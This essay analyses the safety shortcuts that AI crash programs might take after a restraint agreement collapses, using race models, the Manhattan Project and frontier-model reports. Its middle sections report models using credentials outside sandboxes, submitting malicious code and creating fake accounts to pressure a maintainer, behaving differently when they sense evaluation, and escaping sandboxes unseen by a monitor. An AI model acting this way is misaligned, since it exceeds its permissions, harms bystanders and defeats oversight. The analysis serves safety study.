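# Safety Shortcuts in Crash AI Programs After Restraint Collapses

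## What a rebuild after failed restraint would be, and what it could skip

Under an AI restraint agreement, rival states limit or halt the development of more capable AI. Suppose the United States and China have signed one. For three years, neither has trained a new frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability yet reached, and each has let the other's inspectors into its data centers. Then one government withdraws, or inspectors find a hall full of undeclared chips. Within weeks both countries are training again, and each suspects the other had a head start.

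A rebuild after failed restraint would be a reconstitution race, in which rivals simultaneously rebuild a capability they had given up or frozen, each fearing that the other will finish first. Governments would probably run it as a crash program, putting speed ahead of cost and normal procedure. It is less clear whether they would also take safety shortcuts (dropping, shortening or postponing protective steps to save time), and whether the rebuild would then be more dangerous than the competition the agreement had ended. No AI agreement of this depth has existed, so the evidence has to come from related cases, not all of which ended badly: formal models of races, wartime and Cold War weapons programs, the nuclear test moratorium that broke down in 1961, vaccines that governments wanted in a hurry, and the behavior of AI companies under competition.

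### The agreement that would have to fail

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at every mental task), have proposed a form of deep restraint. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for a coalition led by the United States and China and a halt that could last decades. They measure training runs in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, and would ban any run above 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and runs below 10^22 would need no approval. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both exceed the proposed ceiling.

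A second rule would bar anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them would reach the training limit of 10^22 operations in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach the limit of 10^24. A cheater who wants a frontier model therefore needs thousands of chips, and Scher and colleagues would look for those through supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers.

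Limits on computing power alone would become less effective over time, because methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after four years, a run at the 10^24 ceiling would achieve what takes 81 times as many operations today. So they would also restrict research, and would check compliance by interviewing researchers (they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills) and by verifying that the permitted mid-sized runs use only approved methods.

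A rebuild would depend more on what the draft leaves in place than on what it bans. Existing models could keep running, and the chips would stay where they are, under monitoring. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that decided to break out might therefore do so quickly, whereas rebuilding scrapped chips and factories might take a decade or more. They accept this so that people can keep using today's AI, and rely on inspection and enforcement to contain the risk. A country that restarted under these terms would have its buildings, power supply and chips from the first day. If the technical work took months rather than ten years, a month of safety testing would be a large and noticeable part of the schedule.

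Scher and colleagues also describe how the agreement might collapse. Countries outside it might build the forbidden systems, or a member might do so in secret. Leaders could then have to weigh the danger of someone else's covert project against the danger of nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They would be judging a rival they do not trust, since the draft's premise is that Beijing and Washington will each assume the other is hiding chips. Enforcement begins with diplomacy and sanctions and can go as far as disrupting a project, so a country that left would have reason to finish before the others could stop it.

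Washington and Beijing have made no agreement of this kind, so there are no limits for either to break, though a few companies voluntarily paused training in 2026. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from nonstate actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). During Xi's state visit to the United States in late September, the two sides agreed on a dialogue about risks and benefits, with its next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. As of November 17, the talks had not yet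 taken place, and the two sides had not explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is unclear whether they met before the end of the month.

### How developers make a frontier model, and where safety work comes in

Pre-training comes first. Engineers train a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, correcting the weights slightly after each guess. This takes thousands of chips weeks or months. Programmers can't read and debug the resulting behavior as code, which is why much of the safety work consists of watching what the model does.

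Security matters from this stage on, both to protect models and secrets from theft and to contain models during training and testing. The finished weights are a file, so a spy who copies it has the product of the whole training run. Such a theft is worth more than usual in a reconstitution race, because it would give the slower side what it is racing to rebuild.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Models learn to carry out long jobs with little supervision. They can also learn to cheat, because a program that only satisfies the grader's checks scores as well as one that works. Much of alignment work, the research and training meant to make a model act as intended and accept human oversight, happens during this stage.

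A model's conduct can change a great deal between versions. Anthropic tested its Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, two versions later, in 3.1% (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Alignment training shouldn't get credit for the whole drop, since much else changes between versions. But a developer that stopped at the equivalent of Mythos 5 because it was in a hurry would deploy a system that behaves very differently from the later version.

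The fault also appears outside such tests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, found that models in its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against real people who had no part in them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The incident caused no real-world harm. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, so good alignment does not justify weaker containment.

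Evaluation, the third kind of safety work, means testing a model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior. Most of it happens once the model is nearly finished. For example, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The safeguards a release needs depend on that distinction, which nobody can determine from the training data.

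Some of this testing depends on human participants, and more chips would not make them work faster. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had people work with the model on demanding scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria, and had graders assess the results. On that problem, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and doubts that the method would warn of a real jump in ability before it came. He may be right, but a crash program that dropped the exercise would have even less evidence of what its model could do.

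In late 2026, models increasingly recognize when they are being evaluated. A pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under test in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). There are signs that this recognition changes how models behave. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran the public version of the same model on a task built to make cheating easy, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the preceding version, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) says that the company offers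 little or no estimate of how far awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, we can't rule out that part of the fall from 39% to 3.1% came from the model getting better at recognizing sandbox tests.

A low rate of stepping outside the sandbox also doesn't mean that the model lacks the ability. AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The model refused in 64% of all runs, so it got out unnoticed in about one run in six. AISI had switched its safeguards off for the test.

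After testing a model and before releasing it, a developer has its own staff use it. Release adds protections against misuse by customers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, explains that Anthropic issued one underlying model as Fable 5.2 for everyone, with filters on hazardous biology and hacking requests, and as Mythos 5.2 for vetted organizations. For a rebuild, internal use matters more than release, because a government in a reconstitution race may never release anything. It would use the model in secret to write code, break into networks or help build its successor, and a rule that required evaluation before release would never take effect. Even in ordinary commercial development, risks now emerge earlier, during development, according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

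### Skipping a check, shortening it, or running it alongside other work

A developer can save time on a safety check in at least three ways, and these differ a good deal in how much they reduce safety. People who worry about AI races tend to treat them all as one act, "cutting safety."

Skipping a check means not doing it at all. If nobody tests whether the model can help with a biological weapon, for example, the first evidence comes from people using it.

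A shortened check still gives a result, but the rarer the fault, the less reliable that result is. Suppose a hurried team draws only 20 scenarios at random, and the model oversteps at the rates in the earlier sandbox figures. At 39%, the chance of seeing no oversteps is 0.61^20, or about 1 in 20,000. At 3.1%, it is 0.969^20, or about 53%, so the team would more likely than not report a clean result. With 100 scenarios, that 53% drops to about 4%. A quick test is therefore good enough for frequent faults, but the better behaved a model is on average, the longer it takes to find its remaining faults.

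Repairs take time too. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It tightened control of internet access, set up live monitoring of the runs and rethought the design of the tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Two months of repairs would use up a third of a six-month lead.

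Parallel work means starting a later stage before an earlier one is finished. Evaluators can test intermediate versions while training continues, and a second team can prepare the secure data center. This saves time without necessarily dropping a check, and a developer with money to spare can do a lot of it. But a bad result late in the process may force the team to throw away work it has already paid for.

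Running safety tests in parallel with other work protects people only while the results can still stop that work. If staff give a new model access to the company's systems on Monday and the containment tests finish on Friday, the check has been postponed by four days, even though the schedule lists the two as parallel. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the model could do in those four days and whether anyone would really switch it off on Friday if it failed.

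## What models of technology races predict about safety

Whether a team drops a safety check depends partly on what it expects its rival to do, so game theorists have written a good deal about the question. Most of them build on or dispute *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

### The lead and the enmity

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner switches on its system, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

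A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can still win, but only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The leader can raise s until the follower is indifferent between the two:

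s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e

(or s = 1, if Δ/e is greater than 1). The leader would lose the race if it were any more cautious, and being less cautious would add risk without any benefit.

Suppose that before a restraint agreement one country led by 0.4 and enmity stood at 0.8. The leader chose a safety level of s = 0.5, which gave a 50% chance of disaster. During the halt the other country closed most of the gap, so the rebuild starts with a lead of 0.1. Safety falls to 0.125, and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5%. If enmity had also fallen to 0.2 during the halt, safety would return to 0.5. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison is meaningful. In this model, a halt that shrinks the lead raises the chance of disaster unless it also lowers enmity by at least the same factor.

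A collapsed agreement seems more likely to raise hostility, since each government will accuse the other of cheating. But most of the drop in safety in the example comes from the smaller lead. With a lead of 0.1, raising hostility (e) from 0.8 to 1 only lowers safety (s) from 0.125 to 0.1.

If both countries took full precautions, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would be 1 and 0.2 instead of the 0.125 and 0.025 they get from the race. So even after restraint on capabilities had failed, both would gain from a narrower agreement on safety, provided each could check that the other kept it.

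### How many rivals, and what they know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also draw each team's capability, c, at random between 0 and a maximum µ. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little. When µ is small, a modest cut in safety can make up for a lack of skill. With n teams, the best team leads the second-best by µ/(n + 1) on average, so a halt that evens out the teams' capabilities acts like a reduction in µ, which increases the risk whenever the model predicts any.

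They compare three states of knowledge. For two teams with e = 0.8, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 0.5 | 69% | 81% | 79% |
| µ = 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. Whether secrecy is safer than openness depends on µ and e. Under secrecy, only weak teams gamble, so a gamble wins the race only if all teams are weak, which is rare when µ is large. Under openness, the winner gambles whenever the runner-up is close.

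Adding teams increases the danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and when all teams know one another's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams increase the danger at low µ but reduce it at high µ, because a weak team becomes less likely to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that each lab races harder as the number of labs grows. These results imply that a government would usually lower the risk by merging its companies into a single project for the rebuild.

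The advantage of ignorance depends on the strong assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes winning partly a matter of luck. A team's chance of winning depends on the difference in scores and on how decisive the race is. A team that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52% of the time when the model's decisiveness parameter is 1, and 99% of the time when it is 50. Rivals who can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and cut safety less, or that they are close and cut it drastically. The first effect outweighs the second unless the race is highly decisive, so open information is usually safer than private information.

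A rebuild could easily be one of the exceptions. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and both sides of a failed AI agreement would be restoring a kind of model they already knew how to make. From the inspections, they would also have a fairly good count of each other's chips. High decisiveness and good information about a rival are a bad combination, at least until the rebuild goes beyond the old frontier and luck matters again.

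Ignorance of rivals' abilities and intentions can also affect the risk of war. Two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, disagree about whether speed is stabilizing. Sarah Kreps thinks the worst period is a long, murky approach to AI of human-level generality, when states may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions, and that a faster, more transparent race might be steadier. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because rivals cut corners on safety and security. The model of Armstrong and colleagues leaves out war, so secrecy that makes accidents less likely in the model could still make a preventive attack more likely in reality.

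### When the country behind is the reckless one

In the basic model, each team picks its safety level once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models a race that unfolds over time. Two states move gradually through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, from the second level on, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of disaster, and a disaster hurts the rival too. At the top level, a state can deploy without risk, so states have a reason to wait.

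Safety research can make a disaster more likely in the model by making states willing to use technology they had avoided. In an example with enmity of 0.3 and one state a step ahead, neither state uses the most powerful version at its first two levels of knowledge if each use carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Both use it at every stage if the risk is below about 17%. A safety advance that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, though further improvements from there would reduce it. Safety research is less likely to backfire when enmity is high, because hostile rivals are already using their most dangerous versions. Safety methods developed during a halt would therefore have a better chance of helping if the states were more hostile when they rebuilt their programs.

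The other result contradicts what Δ/e implies. A state that has fallen behind has only technology it barely understands. If enmity is high and that technology has a decent chance of winning, the state takes the risk of using it. Once it has caught up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so the risk falls. With moderate enmity or a weak laggard the pattern reverses, because the laggard waits until it has caught up before taking risks.

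Making the rivals more evenly matched could thus make a rebuild safer or more dangerous, depending on what the weaker country would otherwise do. Under a treaty like MIRI's draft, which leaves chips and existing models in place, the weaker country would be quite capable, and after a collapse it would probably be hostile. Those are the conditions under which Stafford and colleagues find a close race safer than an uneven one. I don't think this disagreement is settled, because both results depend on assumptions about how a lead works, but it does mean that a leader shouldn't count on its lead for safety. More enmity never reduces the risk in either model.

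### Agreements that rest on the threat to race again

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask when two rivals could agree not to race if nobody can enforce the agreement. Under the agreement, the leader shares its older discoveries and the laggard gives up its own research toward transformative AI. If either side breaks the agreement, both act as they would have without it, which in most cases means racing. The leader keeps sharing because the laggard could resume its research. The laggard accepts because it gets useful technology without paying for the research or repeating the leader's accidents.

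When the stakes are high, the pact may hold only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is moderate. In one numerical example, the leader must be exactly two steps ahead. At one step, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and at three, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share.

Sharing technology with a laggard can keep it out of a race when paying it cash would fail. If the leader pays cash, the gap widens until the leader can stop paying without provoking a race. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before that point, and a leader that foresees the laggard's move will stop paying even earlier, so the deal unravels from the beginning. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard's threat to race remains credible.

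Scher and colleagues accept the possibility of a quick restart in exchange for letting people keep today's AI. In Stafford and Trager's model, the pact holds because a restart is possible. The pact can also fail when nobody cheats. In one variant, the laggard can't observe the leader's discoveries, so the leader has to hand over something the laggard lacks on a fixed schedule. After a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing new to hand over. The laggard can't tell this from cheating, and the race begins. The model can't be used to predict how careful that race would be, because it gives research the same accident risk in every period.

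Two models from 2026 suggest why restraint, once lost, might not come back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. There is no risk until the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the hazard beyond that point is low, the firms race, and if it is high, a permanent all-out race is not stable. At intermediate hazard levels, racing and restraint are both stable, and the threat of a race can sustain restraint. Restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm gains more by cheating the longer it can advance before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

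Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar middle zone for states. They extend the 2013 model so that the harm from a disaster can exceed the value of a safe win, and they let each state choose between pausing and racing at a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two equal rivals who expect the winner to take everything and luck to play a small part, racing is, by their formulas, the only stable outcome if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Pausing is the only stable outcome if the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value. Between those thresholds, each state would pause if it expected the other to pause, and race if it expected the other to race.

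A credible rumor of cheating would be enough to break an agreement in that zone, even if neither government's interests had changed. The rumor would make it rational for both governments to keep going rather than stop.

### Where the assumptions matter

In all the models so far, more safety means less speed, or at least a later deployment. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 paper, objects that a team needs some safety to be effective in the real world. That is true of part of alignment training, since a model that ignores instructions is of little use to a government in a hurry. Working in parallel also reduces how much safety slows a team. If each unit of safety reduced speed by only half a unit, the same derivation would give s = 2Δ/e, and the rebuild in the example would run at s = 0.25 instead of 0.125. That is still a low level of safety, but a crash program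 with plenty of money could pay for the improvement without needing anything from its rival.

Gan models the stretch from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs cross it in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, both figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the labs share a limit on the fraction of computing power they use for capability research, the stretch takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If every lab must instead put 25% of its computing power into safety research, five times the baseline, but can otherwise race, the chance is still about 54%. Gan simply assumes that half of ordinary safety learning comes with time and needs no dedicated computing power. If that assumption is roughly right, giving safety research more computing power is a poor substitute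 for slowing down.

Fudenberg and Koh's model also includes some benefit from a halt that the 2013 model leaves out. If safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed, and both firms stop for three years just as they reach the edge of what is safe, they could then race at full speed for another three years before outrunning that knowledge. This assumes that researchers make progress on safety while frontier training is frozen, and that no overhang (chips or methods that accumulate during the halt) makes the restart faster than the original race.

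The assumption that a disaster harms both sides equally makes this race less safe, because each side cuts corners partly to stop the other from going first. Suppose instead that a disaster in the leader's laboratory left the follower with the same payoff as the leader's safe victory, 0.2 in the example. The follower would have less reason to step in ahead of a careless leader, and the indifference calculation would give s = 0.3 instead of 0.125. Stafford and colleagues find that this motive disappears when the harm is mostly private, but their main results still hold because each side still wants to win. An escaped model or an engineered virus is unlikely to stay in one country, so the shared case is probably the relevant one for the worst outcomes.

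Finally, the models assume that players know the odds and calculate from them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a race, with 338 participants in the main analysis. In each round a player chose safe development, worth one step, or unsafe development, worth one and a half steps and a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants played no safer when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices, so the results did not support the preregistered hypotheses.

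Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their rival had made one in the round before. Those who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later. Players who were behind took more risks, which fits the frustrated laggard better than the cautious follower of the 2013 model, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. These patterns come from exploratory work on a simple game in which the risk was private, so they are weak evidence about governments. If states behave similarly, a safety check dropped in the first weeks of a rebuild would be hard to restore, and the other side would probably drop one too.

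## The Manhattan Project, 1942–1946

The Manhattan Project was the crash program in which the United States built the first atomic bombs. The Army ran it from 1942 to 1946 under General Leslie Groves, spent about $2 billion, and employed more than 100,000 people at the peak. Workers separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They made plutonium in nuclear reactors at Hanford, Washington, and designed the bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico. For much of the war the project's leaders feared that Germany was ahead, so they had about as strong a reason to cut corners as any government rebuilding AI would have. They cut some corners but kept several checks that took time or money, one of which prevented the project from falling behind schedule.

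### Building Hanford before the pilot results were in

The chemical company DuPont designed and ran the Hanford reactors. In a reactor, splitting uranium atoms release neutrons, which split more atoms or turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. Enrico Fermi's team had operated the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942. The B Reactor at Hanford had to produce 250 megawatts, more than a million times as much power as Fermi's. A pilot reactor started at Oak Ridge in November 1943, but Hanford was already under construction, and the pilot was air-cooled while Hanford's reactors were water-cooled. There was no time to build a closer model, according to Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral-history collection.

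Because this work ran in parallel, a surprise in the physics might turn up only in the finished plant. DuPont's engineers guarded against this by building 2,004 tubes for uranium fuel instead of the 1,500 that theory called for. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a DuPont chemist, recalls that he and his colleague George Graves warned the manufacturing director that the smaller reactor would probably fall short of its design power. The shield blocks that held the tubes were about to leave for Hanford, so the change caused some delay, which Babcock calls acceptable. Some scientists complained that DuPont was too cautious, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

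The B Reactor started up on September 26, 1944, and shut itself down the next day, as the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure* recounts. Some fragments of split uranium decay into iodine-135 and then, over several hours, into xenon-135, which absorbs enough neutrons to stop the chain reaction. The reactor can restart once the xenon has decayed. The physicist John Wheeler had worried about such a substance and had calculated that the reactor could tolerate one of up to about 150,000 barns, a unit for how readily an atom captures neutrons. The highest value then known was about 50,000 barns, but xenon-135 had about 3.5 million.

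With 901 tubes loaded, the reactor could sustain only about 3 megawatts. The physicists predicted 94 megawatts with 1,600 tubes and 216 with all 2,004, and the Manhattan District's official history (1946) calls their analysis remarkably accurate. With only the original 1,500 tubes, the reactor would have run at less than 40% of its design power. It would then have needed more than two months, instead of 25 days, to make the 6.2 kilograms of plutonium in a bomb core. As it was, workers removed the first finished fuel on Christmas Day.

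Because of the extra fuel, the reactor's power could rise much faster than anyone had planned for whenever it started without xenon. Calculations had called for about three control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction, but the engineers had installed nine, and the reactor needed them. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Exploring the Reactor* explains that if the electricity failed, a heavy load of rock would drive rods in at 30 inches a second.

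People who were there disagree about who deserves credit for the margin of extra tubes. The Daily Post names Graves. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room*, Roger Rohrbacher repeats a story that Fermi thought 1,500 tubes were enough and that DuPont's Crawford Greenewalt took the question to Groves. Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, complains that Richard Rhodes's well-known history of the bomb slighted the company's engineers. In every version, the margin came from DuPont. It protected plutonium output at least as much as it protected people, which probably made it easier to defend in a hurry.

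The fuel inspections had the same advantage. Each piece of uranium, called a slug, sat in a sealed aluminum can, and a failed can inside a running reactor could have stopped production. For months nobody found a reliable way to bond the can to the metal, and Hanford had enough bonded slugs for the first reactor only in mid-September 1944, less than two weeks before startup. Inspectors still tested every slug. They sprayed it with a chemical that melts at about 95°C and heated its surface. The coating melted wherever the bond was too poor for the uranium to draw the heat away. Each slug then spent around two days in pressurized steam, which would get in through any leak. Other teams meanwhile prepared a load of unbonded slugs in case the bonding failed altogether.

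Hanford's neighbors got less protection. Used fuel has to sit before chemists dissolve it, so that its short-lived radioactivity can decay. In 1945 the project lengthened this wait from 35 days to 60. Iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, halves every eight days, so 25 more days reduce it by a factor of about nine. The shorter wait was a safety shortcut that had got plutonium to Los Alamos sooner. In 1945 the plants released hundreds of thousands of curies of iodine over the surrounding farmland, and the people who bore the risk did not know about it.

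### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Early in the project, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction might spread around the planet. Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago, reportedly told J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, that even the slightest chance of this should end all work on the bomb. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division, was skeptical from the start. In a 1991 conversation transcribed in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he described how he and others had looked into the possibility. Teller also gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski.

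Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in August 1946. It compares the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose:

1. Two fusing nitrogen nuclei release at most about 17.7 million electronvolts. The three assumed that fusion happens far more readily than anyone had reason to expect.
2. The hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer.
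3. The losses exceed the gains at every temperature. The margin is smallest, with losses about 1.6 times the gains, at roughly 100 billion degrees.
4. To get a reaction going at all, a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air about 57 meters in radius to such a temperature. That would take the complete fission of some 1,500 metric tons of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air.
5. In a fireball that large, the electrons would lose still more energy by colliding with light.

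The test bomb at Trinity, in the New Mexico desert, had a core of about 6 kilograms. The 1946 paper does not contain the three-in-a-million odds of catastrophe that popular accounts often give.

This check could have stopped the whole program, and the project kept it. Time's *The Work of Many Men* reports Teller's view that it was necessary to prove the point. The check needed only a few theorists, who could work on it while everyone else built the bomb, and they had an answer long before there was a bomb to test. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists knew that the Trinity test could not wipe out all life by the time Fermi jokingly took bets there on whether it would.

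They were perhaps a little less sure than that. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions in July had relied on longer extrapolations. The 1946 paper ends by calling further work highly desirable, since the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The people who judged the risk were also building the bomb. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics from outside the nuclear field, objected in early 1946 to plans for an underwater test. He feared that if the public learned how weak the case for safety was, it might turn against science altogether.

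The theorists turned out to be right. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as the oceans contain.

### The explosion at the Philadelphia Navy Yard

Navy scientists had meanwhile found another way to enrich uranium. They put liquid uranium hexafluoride in the gap between a steam-heated pipe and a cooled one, and the lighter uranium-235 gradually collected near the hot wall and rose. They worked in isolation from the Army's project and in competition with it, according to the Naval Submarine League. Groves took up the method only in mid-1944. He then gave a contractor about three months to build a full-size plant at Oak Ridge, while the men who would run it trained at the Navy's pilot plant in Philadelphia.

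In late August an officer at Oak Ridge asked ten soldiers to volunteer for a special job. They learned little more than that it was very dangerous and involved an untried process, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex (2013). Anyone could leave the room, but nobody did. Within a week one of them, Arnold Kramish, was working beside two civilian engineers, Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs. On September 2 Bragg and Meigs were trying to unclog pipes that held liquid uranium hexafluoride and high-pressure steam, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Douglas Paul Meigs*. Steam turns that compound into hydrofluoric acid, which burns skin and lungs. The pipes burst, killing both engineers and injuring Kramish. A radioactive cloud spread over much of the Navy Yard, according to the museum's *Peter Newport Bragg, Jr*.

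Of the project's fatal accidents, this one can best be attributed to deadline pressure. Groves wanted the big plant almost immediately, so new men learned an unproven process on equipment that nobody fully understood. The same clogged pipe might still have killed someone in a slower program, but its leaders could have told the men what they were handling before asking them to volunteer.

### How secrecy made Oak Ridge less safe

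Groves divided the project into compartments so that most people knew only what their own job required. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)* explains that workers at Oak Ridge had to call uranium by the code name Tuballoy, under threat of imprisonment. *Los Alamos From Below*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, describes how this secrecy affected safety.

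Emilio Segrè, a senior physicist from Los Alamos, went to Oak Ridge because the staff there kept getting their uranium measurements wrong. The Army had resisted the visit. Segrè saw men wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They saw no reason not to. The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much in one place. But water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more effectively, so as little as a hundredth of that amount can start a chain reaction in solution. The radiation could kill people nearby, even though the solution would not explode like a bomb.

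Two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe quantities, one for solutions and one for dry powder. Feynman then toured the plant and found conditions worse than Segrè had reported. For example, boxes of uranium stood on both sides of the same wall, and neutrons pass through walls. The simple remedies were to space out the boxes and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them. On Oppenheimer's instructions, he added that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

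The engineers then made their own calculations and redesigned the new plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. When Feynman came back to review the blueprints, he pointed at random to a symbol he didn't recognize and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the lines and found a flaw.

Feynman told this story decades later and may have embellished it, but the National Park Service confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge. The production plants there had no accidental chain reaction until 1958. Safety improved because an outside group could refuse to vouch for the plant and the officer in charge cared about its judgment.

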